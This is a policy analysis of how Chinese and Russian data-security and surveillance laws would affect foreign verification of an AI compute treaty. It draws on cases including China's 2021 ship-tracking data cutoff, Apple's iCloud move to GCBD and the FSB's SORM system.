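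The legal texts limit how state bodies collect and use data. Article 38 of the Data Security Law restricts them to the data they need for their statutory duties and requires them to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential. Under Article 32 (formerly 30) of the Cybersecurity Law, regulators may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose, and officials who break the rule face disciplinary action. The 2025 regulation also forbids inspectors from collecting business information unrelated to data security.

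However, most of these limits apply to regulators and would do little to restrain a state security officer. An inspector who checked the data centre's defences could not lawfully pass its customer list to an investigator for another use, but the investigator could request the list under Article 35 on national security grounds. Article 35 requires strict approval, but the public cannot see how agencies apply that requirement. Neither law provides for an independent court to authorise the request or requires anyone to tell a foreign party that officers have read its data. Cory is therefore more persuasive about how the laws are enforced than about what they say.

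The easing of export rules does not answer his objection, because it concerns what companies may send abroad and does not change official access. A new rule on risk assessments eased the burden on companies but also strengthened supervision. Sinocism's *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) translates the order, which the CAC adopted in June 2026 and issued with the industry and public security ministries. It requires holders of important data to assess their risks every year. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* compares the order with the draft and finds that the final version gives companies 20 working days to report instead of 10 and no longer requires a fixed template. Companies must also keep the reports for at least three years, and the police and state security may check them at any time.

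### The sensor stream

The hypothetical data centre's sensors record power draw and network traffic. No published catalogue is known to list treaty sensor data, so its classification has to be inferred from similar cases.

The closest examples are in the Beijing Municipal Government's 2025 list of restricted data exports for its free-trade zone, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*. It treats operating data from an area's electric-car charging network, including the chargers' location, current use and running time, as important once the data cover a certain share of the area. The list also includes traffic-monitoring data from critical infrastructure for connected vehicles. Power and traffic readings from AI data centres are at least as sensitive, since they could show how much computing a country is doing and where. Zhou and colleagues describe an official industry standard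 for industrial companies that also names AI security among the criteria for important data.

However, the definition requires that a leak could "directly" endanger national security or another listed interest. One site's total power use for a month would hardly meet this test, but second-by-second readings from every large AI site in China probably would. Because precision and scale are part of the definition, the verifier could make the data less likely to meet it by asking for coarser data, though this would weaken the evidence.

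The other treaty records would be easier to classify. The Beijing list restricts AI source code, foundation-model data and test data when companies export them as part of AI training data. A verifier would need much the same files to test a workload log. The list also includes large sets of customs records for leading chip and AI companies, which suggests that officials would regard a national compute registry as important data or even core data.

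The company would have to classify the data first, but the government would make the final decision. An official guide to protecting data-centre customers' data places data-centre services, including model training and the scheduling of computing power, in China's catalogue of telecoms services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms, would therefore probably be the responsible authority. It has also prepared an approval draft of a new guide to identifying important telecoms data. Regional authorities and the national coordinating body could also be involved. The foreign verifier would have no formal role in the decision.

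If the ministry notified the company that its readings were important data, the company would have to apply to the CAC for permission to export them. The CAC would assess whether the export would endanger national security or the public interest. Its past decisions suggest that it might approve some kinds of data and refuse others. For example, it could approve the power readings but refuse the network traffic, which is better evidence of whether the chips have taken part in a large training run. Approval would cover only the purpose, type and scale of data that the company had declared. If the verifier later wanted an extra sensor or more frequent readings, the company would probably have to apply again.

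A refusal would leave the full readings on the server in the building. The verifier would receive nothing, or only a summary that the authorities had cleared, while the police and state security could still obtain everything under Article 35. Classification as important data would also make the server easier for them to find. The company's annual risk report would state what kinds of important data it held, where it stored them and how it protected them, including its use of encryption. The report would omit the data itself, but the provincial authority would pass the report to the police without being asked.

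A treaty might require the company to send the readings anyway. The company would then have to weigh that duty against these fines in the National People's Congress translation:

| Conduct by the company | Ordinary cases | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request from the police or state security (Article 35) | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | No higher level |
| Giving data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval (Article 36) | Up to 1 million yuan | Up to 5 million yuan |
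| Exporting important data unlawfully (Article 31) | Up to 1 million yuan | Up to 10 million yuan |

A company that refuses Chinese officers can be fined up to about $74,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate, and one that unlawfully exports important data can be fined up to about $1.5 million. A company can also lose its business licence for a serious case of either kind of unauthorised transfer. The law does not set that penalty for a refusal under Article 35, although officials could still apply informal pressure. Individual managers can be fined up to 100,000 yuan for a refusal and up to 1 million yuan for a serious unlawful export. Unless the treaty's implementing law changed these rules, the company would be safest if it let the officers read the server and sent the verifier nothing without written permission.

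## How China has treated foreign-linked sensors and chips

China has never had to apply its data laws to a treaty sensor, but it has applied them to other devices that sent data abroad, or that officials suspected of doing so. Between 2020 and 2025, these included ship-tracking receivers, weather stations and an American AI chip. In the shipping case, Chinese companies cut off foreign customers although no published rule on ship signals required it.

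### Ship tracking

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly so that other ships can avoid them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, requires ships above 300 gross tonnage to carry an AIS transmitter. Anyone near the coast with a simple receiver can pick up the broadcasts, and tracking companies combine many such feeds and sell the result to traders, banks and ports. Satellites can pick them up too, but much less often. According to FreightWaves' *Latest supply chain challenge*, a satellite passes over an area every 90 minutes, while a coastal receiver gets a signal from a ship every 30 to 45 seconds.

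Chinese state security officers had been closing down private receivers since 2020. A report by the state broadcaster CCTV (2021) describes a radio amateur surnamed Zheng in the southern port of Zhanjiang. In 2016 a foreign maritime data company offered him a free receiver and an account showing ships worldwide if he supplied electricity and an internet connection. The receiver ran for more than four years on his balcony, less than three kilometres from a naval port. Officers found over 700 stations that companies and hobbyists had set up along China's coast and at its river ports. They seized much of the equipment and intercepted more than 10,000 gigabytes of shipping data bound for other countries.

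A ship broadcasts its position openly, so a single report is no secret. But one of the officers told CCTV that anyone who collected the raw data for long enough could work out how many sensitive ships used the area and extract military and economic intelligence. Daley makes the same argument about a long series of compliance reports from an AI laboratory. CCTV cited the Counterespionage Law and the Data Security Law as the basis for the seizures. It also conceded that China still had no detailed rules on who could collect AIS data and where, or how they could store and use it.

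CCTV's report came out on 1 November 2021, the day a third law, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect. Foreign companies were already losing the coastal data. The tracking firm Windward saw signals drop on 26 and 27 October and again around 3 to 5 November, according to GTR's *China shipping data loss could be a 'breeding ground' for fraud*.

Estimates of the fall in vessel location data vary widely, partly because companies counted different things. The data provider VesselsValue estimated that coastal data fell 90% between 28 October and 15 November, while two other sources put the drop at up to 45% (Saul and Baptista, 2021, *Off the grid*). The *Financial Times* reported a fall from more than 15 million signals a day in October to about 1 million in early November, but Bloomberg could not immediately verify this (Daily Maverick, 2021). VesselsValue also counted 100,000 ships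 sending signals on 28 October and just over 15,000 on 17 November (Index1520, 2021, *New law in China coincides with massive cut in vessel location data*). Windward put the loss of traffic data at 70% to 80%, but its figure included many small boats and inland vessels.

Tracking of large ships suffered much less. Kpler's *How China's focus on data security impacts AIS signals* (2021) reports that providers lost between 20% and 60% of their working coastal receivers, but that Kpler's own coverage hardly changed because receivers overlap and satellites still worked. Only ten of the 683 liquefied gas carriers Kpler was following had a latest position more than a day old. Kpler sells tracking data and had reason to reassure its customers, but Windward also said it was tracking larger ships at normal levels.

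About a month after the first drop, Windward saw no sign that the coastal data were recovering. The blackout proved temporary, but it is unclear how much of the feed foreign companies got back, or on what terms.

It is also unclear what the law required. Neither of the new data laws mentions ship signals. The Personal Information Protection Law, which most news reports blamed, fits badly because a cargo ship's position is hardly personal information. Withorne (2022), in *Maritime monitoring*, thinks the Data Security Law had more potential to restrict foreign access. FreightWaves reports that many Chinese providers stopped transmitting until they understood the rules, since a violation could bring heavy penalties. An employee of Elane, a Beijing company whose AIS platform had about 2.5 million users, told Saul and Baptista that the company had stopped all dealings with foreign entities and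 now supplied only domestic users.

Charlotte Cook, VesselsValue's head trade analyst, said that national security authorities had ordered the removal of some coastal equipment at the start of November and let only "qualified parties" keep theirs (CNN, quoted in Praxis' *Four Steps to Crisis*). Nobody outside China can tell how much of the fall came from such orders and how much from companies' caution. The first drop came several days before the new law took effect, which suggests that companies were acting in advance, but earlier, unpublicised orders could also explain it.

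China's foreign ministry said that all the receivers were operating normally. This may well have been true, since a receiver can work normally while serving only domestic customers and sending nothing abroad. Global Times' *US media shift responsibility for global supply chain disruption onto China* (2021) quoted a Chinese shipping analyst, Wu Minghua, who said that China had never tried to block the signals and that there was "nothing worth concealing" in them. Less than four weeks earlier, CCTV had reported that the same signals could reveal the navy's movements.

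The providers' behaviour made commercial sense, since withholding data unnecessarily loses a company some foreign customers, but exporting it unlawfully risks a fine or worse. The safe harbour in the CAC's 2025 guidance on important data should make companies less nervous. But the guidance would not protect anyone from a counterespionage inquiry, and the officers who seized the coastal receivers also relied on the Counterespionage Law.

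### Weather stations

In March 2021, Ministry of State Security officers found a device near an important military base that was sending its exact location and several kinds of weather data directly abroad. Pekingnology's *Ministry of State Security revealed three data security breaches* (2021) translates the ministry's account. A man surnamed Li had bought the device online and installed it himself, and people across the country had bought more than 100 similar sets. The data went to the website of a foreign weather-observation organisation. The ministry said a foreign government department had founded the organisation in the name of research, and that one of the department's main tasks was to supply weather analysis to its country's military. Officers ordered the owners to take the equipment down.

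In 2022 the ministry, the China Meteorological Administration and the state secrets agency jointly issued regulations on foreign-linked weather detection and data (China Daily). The three agencies then spent much of 2023 inspecting stations across the country. On 31 October 2023 the ministry announced that they had inspected more than 3,000 foreign-linked sites and investigated more than ten agents for overseas equipment. They found hundreds of illegal sites in more than 20 provinces that were sending data abroad in real time. Foreign governments had directly funded some of these sites, and some were near military units (China Daily). Zhuang, in the *South China Morning Post*, adds that some devices were small, easy to install and hard to spot.

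All these figures come from the ministry, which did not name the foreign countries involved. If it found hundreds of illegal sites among more than 3,000 foreign-linked stations, it did not call most of those stations illegal.

The law was much clearer for weather stations than it had been for ships. According to a CNN report on KEYT's website, the ministry said the foreign parties had no administrative licences, had not submitted their data to the Chinese meteorological authorities, and had no approval to send the data abroad. It said this broke both the Data Security Law and the separate rules on weather data. The authorities were therefore enforcing written conditions, and there is little sign that station owners did more than the rules required. The security and secrecy departments handle violations that also involve national security or secrecy law, and anyone who has committed a crime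 can be prosecuted (China Daily).

A foreign-linked weather station could evidently operate lawfully in China, but its owner had to give the data to the Chinese authorities. If China licensed treaty sensors on the same terms, the state would receive its own copy of the power and network readings, and the security services would not need to send an officer to the data centre to get them.

### Nvidia's H20 chips

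The American company Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of more powerful AI chips in 2023. The US government also blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then lifted the ban in July. Between those decisions, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make the US Commerce Department require export-controlled AI chips to have a location-checking mechanism, to keep them out of China (Deutsche Welle).

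On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 chip and to submit supporting material. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. As its main reasons for concern, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature", as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates it.

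Neither reason is evidence that an H20 contains such a function. The bill has not passed, and a company may know how to build a tracking feature without having built it into this product. Nvidia denied the allegation, and a spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune (2025)).

The summons required Nvidia to explain itself but did not ban purchases of the chip. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on 12 August, reports that the authorities had separately spent several weeks sending notices to a range of firms to discourage them from using the H20. The notices were firmest about government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described discouragement rather than a legal ban, though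 in practice such official advice may differ little from an instruction.

Security may not have been the only motive. The summons came in the same month that Washington let Nvidia back into the Chinese market, and China also wants to build up its own chip industry. But the CAC's complaint matters for an AI treaty because some verification proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's, would have chips prove their location. The CAC treated even the possibility of location tracking as a security risk that called for an official explanation. Chinese customers might also hesitate to buy chips with a treaty location check unless their government had publicly approved it.

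### Sensors that China had agreed to

These three cases are weak evidence of how China would treat a treaty sensor, because China had not signed an agreement to host any of the devices involved. Zheng's receiver and the illegal weather stations sent data abroad without official permission, and the H20 alarmed the CAC because of a feature that American politicians wanted for their own purposes. A treaty sensor would stand at a declared site with China's consent, and China would presumably receive similar readings from American data centres in return. Officials would then have far less reason to treat the sensor as a spying device, and a nervous company could point to the treaty.

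They are better evidence of what could happen if the agreement were incomplete. International rules covered part of the ship-tracking system, since the IMO requires ships to carry transmitters. But FreightWaves notes that the IMO has no say in how governments use the signals once someone on shore has received them. Foreign companies depended on getting the signals from shore, which the rules did not cover, and they lost that access. An AI treaty that provided for sensors in a data centre, but not for the transmission of their readings, would have the same weakness.

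If China joined such a treaty and then passed a new data law, the company running the hypothetical data centre might suspend the verifier's feed while its lawyers studied the text, as the AIS providers did in 2021. The sensors would keep recording to the server in the building, where the police and state security could still demand the readings. The verifier's loss of access is a separate problem from who might read a foreign party's data, which is the subject of much of the debate about Chinese law.

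The verifier would also have to guess why the feed had stopped. Charles Ike of the tracking firm Pole Star told GTR that the loss of coastal data made it hard to tell ships that had deliberately turned off their transmitters from ships that were simply out of range. A data centre could likewise stop sending data because a lawyer had advised caution or because the operator was hiding a forbidden training run. The hypothetical site would need only 28 hours for such a run at half speed, so even a weekend's pause would be long enough to hide one.

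The authorities might offer a cleared summary instead of the full feed, but the verifier would have little reason to trust it. An anonymous maritime analyst told FreightWaves that if the Chinese government filtered ship-tracking (AIS) data through one company, users would have to assume the data had been tampered with. Shipping companies could check a ship's reported position by satellite, but a verifier could not use satellites to check a reported AI workload.

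## Apple's transfer of Chinese iCloud data in 2018

Apple faced a demand to bring data into China, unlike the owners of ship receivers and weather stations, who got into trouble for sending data out. In 2018 it moved its Chinese customers' accounts on iCloud, its online storage service for photographs, email, documents and phone backups, from the United States to China. It had a state-owned company run the service and began storing the encryption keys in China as well. iCloud users' files are very different from treaty records, but a treaty verifier would have to settle the same questions Apple did about who holds the data, where, and who can decrypt them.

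### The notice, the handover and the move to China Telecom

On 12 July 2017, Apple signed a cooperation agreement with the government of Guizhou, a province in south-western China, according to Liu's *Chairman of Apple's Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators* (2025). Apple promised to invest $1 billion in data centres there. On 10 January 2018, it announced that Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) would operate iCloud for mainland Chinese accounts from 28 February and store all their data in China (Caixin Global, *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations*, 2018).

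Ma and Yang (2018) quote Apple as giving two reasons for the transfer, a faster and more reliable service and new regulations on who may operate cloud services. Apple later explained that Chinese law required cloud services offered to Chinese citizens to be run by a Chinese company and their data to stay in China. It had argued unsuccessfully against applying these laws to iCloud (Arab News' *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018)). The rule about operators put a Chinese company between Apple and its customers. Many reports mention only the storage rule, which they trace to the Cybersecurity Law, but that rule alone would have let Apple run iCloud itself from a building in Guizhou.

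Apple notified its users by email and phone alerts. They could accept GCBD's terms or stop using iCloud and keep their files on their own devices. Apple said it would not move an account until its owner had agreed, and that more than 99.9% of current users had done so by late February. The change did not affect people who had set their country or region to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. TechNode (2018) notes that anyone who switched iCloud off would have to accept the new terms before turning it back on.

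GCBD took over iCloud in mainland China on 28 February. It also became responsible for the legal and financial side of the service (Dou 2018, *Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Takes Over iCloud in China's Mainland*).

The data moved again within five months. In July 2018 the state-owned operator China Telecom announced on WeChat that GCBD had transferred the Chinese iCloud data to China Telecom's Tianyi cloud storage service, and Apple confirmed the change to TechCrunch (MacRumors (2018)). Apple normally used outside storage companies, relying on Amazon, Google and Microsoft elsewhere. In China, though, the arrangement meant that three organisations might receive an order: GCBD as the provider, China Telecom as the owner of the servers, and Apple as the supplier of the software.

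### Who owned the operator

There is strong evidence that the state owned GCBD, though some reports call it a private company. Ma and Yang, in the official newspaper China Daily, describe it as owned by Guizhou's provincial government. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, also calls it state-owned. Arab News reports that the province set it up and funded it in 2014. Liu also describes a large state-owned enterprise under the province, but dates its founding to February 2018, with registered capital of 1.7 billion yuan. The two dates may refer to different companies in one group. Xu Hao, who became chairman in 2023, had been a vice mayor of the provincial capital. In September 2025 the province announced that it was investigating him for alleged serious violations of discipline and law.

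Users now contract with a company that has a different name, AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology, though Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, last revised in September 2026, still abbreviates it to "GCBD". One version of Apple's guidelines for police gives an address at Guizhou-Cloud for requests about Chinese accounts, and another gives one at AIPO Cloud. Liu still called Guizhou-Cloud the exclusive operator in 2025, so AIPO Cloud probably belongs to the same group. The province may not own all of it, since Arab News describes the data centre as a joint venture with Apple.

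The operator would have had a duty to cooperate with Chinese intelligence even if it were privately owned. Because it is state-owned, the government can replace its managers, which makes it even less likely to resist an improper request.

### Which files Apple could decrypt

Nearly everything in iCloud is encrypted, but in January 2018 Apple also had the keys to most of it. *Apple in China*, a post published that month by the American cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes a way to test for this. Suppose someone slips in a mud puddle, destroys their phone and forgets their password. If Apple's support staff can still help them recover their files, they were not the only one with a key.

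Apple's *iCloud security overview* explains how the service works today:

1. The user's phone creates encryption keys and encrypts most files before uploading them.

2. For ordinary services such as photographs and backups, the phone also uploads the keys to Apple, which stores them apart from the files.

3. When the user signs in on a new device, Apple's servers use the keys to decrypt the files.

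4. For a few kinds of data, including saved passwords and health records, the keys stay on the user's own devices. This is end-to-end encryption, and Apple cannot read these files.

The system worked in broadly the same way in 2018. According to Apple's documentation from that time, quoted in Katalov's *Legal and Technical Implications of Chinese iCloud Operations* (2018), Apple split each file into encrypted pieces, stored them with outside companies, and kept the keys itself.

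Apple keeps its copies of the keys in hardware security modules, specialised machines that protect keys from theft and release or use them only under set rules. How much protection they give depends on those rules. Apple's *iCloud encryption* states that, once a user has signed in, Apple's servers can obtain the keys to services such as Photos without further action by the user. Green describes a stricter design, which Apple used for saved passwords. The machine released a key only to someone who entered the user's passcode, and erased the key after too many wrong guesses. Apple built it so that its own staff could not open it.

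### Where the keys went

In its January announcement, Apple promised strong protections and no "backdoors", but Green was still unsure what would happen to the keys. He saw two possibilities. GCBD might only replace Amazon or Google in storing encrypted files, with the keys still in the United States. Or Apple might move the keys to China too, which could substantially weaken protection for its Chinese users.

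Green found the first possibility hard to believe. He doubted that Chinese police would accept having to contact California whenever they wanted to read a file stored in Guizhou. Under that arrangement, Apple could also have wiped every Chinese account instantly. He did not claim to know the answer, and his main complaint was that Apple had not given one.

In February 2018, Apple confirmed that it would store the encryption keys to Chinese accounts in China (Arab News). Previously, a government that wanted the contents of a Chinese account had to go through the American legal system, but now the Chinese authorities could use their own. Jeremy Daum, a translator of Chinese law, pointed out that Chinese police can collect evidence under their own internal procedures, without independent court review. Apple's promise to answer only valid legal requests was therefore a much weaker safeguard in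 China than in the United States.

Reports at the time disagreed about who controlled the encryption keys. MacRumors' *Apple Transfers Chinese Users' iCloud Data to State-Run Servers in China* (2018) reported on the day of the handover that GCBD's servers would host the keys along with the accounts. Apple maintained that it alone would control them.

Both sides could agree that the keys were in China. Apple's claim was about control, and a company can control a machine in another country if only its own staff and software can operate it. Apple's account is harder to reconcile with the claim that GCBD hosted the keys on its own servers, and with a clause in the 2018 terms, quoted by Katalov, that Apple and GCBD "will have access to all data that you store on this ...". Apple's control of the keys hardly mattered if GCBD had access to readable files. The clause may have been a broad legal permission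 that GCBD had no technical means to use. The current terms provide only that GCBD "may have access" to users' data and may disclose it under applicable law.

Katalov, whose company Elcomsoft had built a tool for downloading and decrypting iCloud data, tried to work out where the keys were stored without access to Apple's systems. He created a Chinese account, which required an Apple device and a Chinese internet address, and compared its traffic with that of accounts from other countries. The links to stored files differed, but the requests for keys looked much the same, and the last address he could trace belonged to Apple in California. Apple's internal routing hid the machine behind that address, so the test could neither confirm nor refute Apple's account. A treaty verifier would have the same difficulty with key hardware that it could not inspect.

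The Hacker News (2021) and Statt, in *Apple's iCloud partner in China will store user data*, misleadingly describe iCloud data as end-to-end encrypted. If most files had been, Apple would have had no usable keys to move. Apple's guidelines for police outside the United States state that it keeps its keys in American data centres, but this probably doesn't cover mainland Chinese accounts, because the Chinese-language edition treats those accounts separately and refers police to GCBD.

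### The New York Times investigation

In May 2021 the *New York Times* published an investigation based on internal Apple documents and interviews with current and former employees and security experts. According to *Data from Apple's Chinese customers held by state-owned company* (Pollack and Kern, 2021), the investigation's main conclusion was that the arrangement could make it easy for the Chinese government to obtain customers' data.

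Apple at first wanted to keep the keys in the United States (MacRumors' *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021)), but later agreed to put them in its Chinese data centres. According to The Next Web, GCBD's employees had extensive control over how iCloud worked in China, while Apple monitored the operation from abroad. This doesn't contradict Apple's claim about the keys but makes it less reassuring, because people who run a building and its network have many opportunities to interfere with the machines inside.

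The Times also reported that Apple normally kept keys in security modules made by the French company Thales, but had built its own modules for China, based on the Apple TV set-top box. Apple disputed this and said that its Chinese data centres had its most sophisticated protections, but didn't specify whether they used Thales equipment. Hardware that Apple built itself could still be secure, but outsiders have less reason to trust a design that only its maker has examined.

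The change of provider also meant that Chinese police could avoid the American procedure for obtaining the contents of an account, without any change in American law. Apple's guidelines require governments outside the United States to comply with the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act when they request such contents, for example by using a legal assistance treaty, except in emergencies. The Chinese-language guidelines add that, since 28 February 2018, police should send requests about mainland iCloud accounts directly to GCBD. The current terms make GCBD the provider, put the contract under Chinese law, and give Apple a position equivalent to "an additional party". According to The Next Web, Apple no longer had to deal with the government's demands directly, and GCBD could meet them all.

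Apple replied, "We have never compromised the security of our users or their data in China," and said that it obeyed the law there and did everything it could to keep customers' data safe. Senator Marsha Blackburn accused it of giving Beijing "the keys to peer into the lives of millions of Chinese users". Her accusation goes further than the evidence. The Times investigation described how officials could get access, but the published accounts of it do not show that they had obtained iCloud data in bulk.

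### Chinese requests before and after the transfer

Every six months, Apple publishes the number of government requests it has received. From mid-2013 to mid-2017 it received 176 requests for Chinese account data and handed over no content, such as photographs, emails or backups (Arab News). The table compares the last half-year before the transfer with three later ones. The figures come from Apple's *Report on Government and Private Party Requests for Customer Information* for late 2017, from TechNode (2020) for early 2019, and from Apple's reports for late 2020 and late 2025.

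| Period | Account requests from mainland China | Accounts named | Requests that produced content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2017 | 35 | 585 | 0 |
| January–June 2019 | 25 | Nearly 15,700 | At most 1 |
| July–December 2020 | 35 | 90 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 441 | 2,461 | 293 |

Chinese government requests for data did not surge immediately after the transfer. Almost three years later, the number of requests was the same as before, and only three had produced content. By late 2025, there were far more requests, and two-thirds of them produced content. Apple challenged or rejected only three of the 441 requests, or 0.7%, compared with 13% worldwide.

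Other countries' figures suggest that the Chinese legal route contributed to the high number of requests that produced content. In the same half-year, Japan made 843 account requests and received no content, while Germany made 3,121 and received content twice. Mainland China accounted for 293 of the 301 requests that produced content in the whole Asia-Pacific region. But the route through GCBD cannot be the only explanation for such high numbers, since Apple also provided content in response to 1,942 of Brazil's 3,952 requests. The figures don't show why the Chinese total rose so long after the transfer.

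Apple's reports on government requests have other limits. A single request can name thousands of accounts, as the 2019 figures show, and Apple does not report how many accounts' contents it gave to China. Apple said in 2018 that the reports would include requests for data in the Chinese data centre and that it would not answer "bulk" requests. Its contracts also require service providers to apply its standards to government requests. But outsiders cannot check whether GCBD tells Apple about every request, particularly if an intelligence officer has ordered it to keep one secret. The reports have a separate category for American national security requests but none for Chinese ones. They would also omit any access without a request, for instance by an employee or through the storage servers.

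### End-to-end encryption in mainland China

In December 2022 Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of iCloud, including phone backups, photographs and notes. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the setting would come to China too (iMore's *iCloud's new end-to-end encryption feature is coming to China*). When Apple later withdrew the setting from new users in Britain, it said in a notice that the setting was still available everywhere else. The September 2026 terms for mainland China include a clause offering it. In principle, then, Chinese users can now keep both Apple and GCBD from reading their backups.

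According to Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, when someone turns the feature on, the user's device tells Apple's security modules to delete their copies of the keys, which they do immediately and permanently. The device then creates new keys for future files and never sends them to Apple.

The setting is off by default, and users must first arrange another way to recover their data, because Apple cannot help them once it is on. The provider can still read email, contacts and calendars, as well as some information about files, such as when the user last changed them. Apple has not published how many people in China use the setting. A clause in a contract also does not prove that the Chinese version works exactly as Apple's general documentation describes. Green raised this doubt about saved passwords in 2018, when he wrote that either the Chinese government would have no access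 to some data, or Apple had weakened the Chinese version. He thought that "probably there's nothing funny going on", but outsiders had no way to be sure.

Still, the Chinese terms are evidence that China doesn't always insist on being able to read data stored on its territory. It may tolerate strong encryption for consumers because few of them turn it on, or because the police have other ways to get into a suspect's phone. Neither reason would apply to a treaty's workload logs.

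### Applying the case to workload logs

Suppose a treaty verifier holds the only keys to the hypothetical data centre's workload logs and keeps those keys abroad. This resembles iCloud before 2018, except that the logs are stored in the host state. An officer could copy the encrypted logs from the server but would have to ask the verifier to decrypt them.

The host state might accept this when the treaty began and ask for changes later. It could first require a state-owned company to run the server, then move the files to another contractor, and finally ask for the key hardware to be kept inside the country so that the system would keep working if an international connection failed. Each request could sound reasonable on its own. In Apple's case, the operator, the location of the files and the location of the keys changed together, and the storage contractor changed a few months later, but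 these changes were technically independent of one another. Once the key hardware was inside the country, the verifier might truthfully say that it still controlled the keys, but officers could now seize the hardware or pressure the local staff who maintained it.

The logs' security would then depend heavily on the hardware's design. If the hardware worked like the standard iCloud system, anyone who gained control of the verifier's software might be able to decrypt everything. If it worked like the vault for saved passwords, it could erase the keys when someone tampered with it. That would keep the logs secret but could also destroy the verifier's evidence, so the verifier would need a second copy of the keys abroad. The keys that Apple stored in China open only Chinese customers' data, and a treaty body could at least copy that precaution by using different keys for each country.

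Unlike the iCloud photographs that GCBD stores, which customers took, workload logs are written by the data centre company itself. The company knows who its customers are and which jobs they have run before it encrypts anything, so an officer could ask it for that information. Keeping the keys abroad would protect only what the company did not already know. Sensor readings are more like iCloud data, because a sealed sensor could encrypt its measurements before they reached the company's server.

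Apple's refusal to answer bulk requests would also do little to protect treaty monitoring data. Reading the messages of much of China's population would require access to millions of accounts, but an intelligence service could learn what one data centre had been doing from a single set of logs, which an ordinary, narrow request could cover.

A treaty body would have more bargaining power than Apple did. Apple already had millions of customers and much of its supply chain in China when the rules changed. Its sales in Greater China were more than $40 billion, almost 15% of its total, in its last fiscal year before the Times investigation (Pollack and Kern). Hackett (2021), in *Apple's unholy compromises in China*, accuses Apple of capitulating to protect that business. A treaty body would have no sales to lose, and the host state would presumably want access to its rivals' data centres in return.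 Before anyone installs a sensor, the parties could settle who runs the server, where the files and keys are kept, and who must agree to any change.

Some of this power would disappear once the system was running. Apple argued in 2018 that withdrawing iCloud from China would leave its customers with less privacy and security than keeping it under the new rules. A verifier whose host state demanded the keys could similarly argue that compromised monitoring was better than none. If the treaty already specified where the keys must be kept, the demand would at least be an open breach, and the other parties could respond before the verifier gave way.

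## Russia's SORM system and direct access to networks

If the hypothetical data centre were in Russia, an officer might be able to get its records without asking anyone, whereas in China the officer would usually have to ask someone, even though that person could hardly refuse. Russian telecoms operators and a growing number of other companies must connect their systems to the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, through SORM, the System for Operative Investigative Activities. FSB officers can then search communications and customer records from their own offices. The law requires a court order for interception, but officers do not have to show it to the company.

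### The equipment, the line and the control panel

SORM has three basic components, according to *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future: hardware and software that the operator installs on its network, control panels that officers use in their own buildings, and a transmission channel connecting the two. *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore*, from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes the operator's part as a server with a dedicated line to FSB equipment. Encryption can protect the line from other eavesdroppers. The operator pays for the device and its installation, according to *Reference Note on Russian Communications Surveillance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

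The judgment in the European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) sets out the technical rules that Russia issued for mobile networks in 1999. Under these rules, an interception works as follows:

1. The operator gives the officers' terminal a password with full access to the system. The terminal then changes the password to keep everyone else out.

2. An officer enters a target and chooses either total interception or "statistical monitoring", which collects the numbers called, the times and the target's location, but no content.

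3. The operator's equipment starts the interception within 30 seconds and sends the results to the terminal.

4. The equipment keeps no log of the targets or of the data it has sent.

Once the operator has handed over the password, its staff have nothing more to do and no record to check later. VAS Experts, a SORM supplier quoted by Recorded Future, wrote that the provider "does not know who the special service is following".

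### SORM-1, SORM-2 and SORM-3

SORM has grown in three stages, which CSIS distinguishes by what they collect. SORM-1 intercepts landline and mobile phone calls, and SORM-2 intercepts internet communications. SORM-3 collects from all media, including social networks and Wi-Fi. Recorded Future notes that it also keeps traffic and subscriber records in a searchable database. Officers can filter the data by name, company, IP address (the number that identifies a device or network on the internet) or part of a street address.

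SORM-3 matters most for treaty records because officers can search its database to see what a data centre was doing before anyone took an interest in it. To listen to a call, by contrast, they have to choose the target beforehand.

### The documents from a SORM developer

In September 2026 the Russian investigative outlet iStories published an account of SORM based on an archive from Ivan Kirsanov, a programmer. Kirsanov worked at MFI Soft from 2023 to 2024, and his job included refining code written by FSB developers (Meduza's *He helped build the surveillance system the FSB uses* (2026)). MFI Soft belongs to the Citadel group, which had 60% to 80% of the Russian SORM market, according to an American government estimate. Two named cybersecurity specialists and an anonymous developer examined the archive, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (September 2026).

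The fullest English summary is *How the system used by the FSB to monitor Russians online works*, from the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva. SORM equipment in the operator's network receives a complete copy of users' traffic and tries to match it to a subscriber. It identifies services by their server names and by statistical features of the connection. Officers can select traffic by IP address, phone number, email address or domain. The system also saves connection statistics and any readable content to a store called "Yanvar" (January), where officers can access them later.

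Encryption limits what SORM can read, and SORM's developers did not try to break it. The system can show that someone visited Google, but not what they searched for. Kirsanov said that even traffic to Yandex, the Russian search company, was hard to analyse. Officers can search unencrypted traffic for particular words, but one of iStories' sources said they rarely did so, because this needs a lot of computing power and little traffic is still unencrypted.

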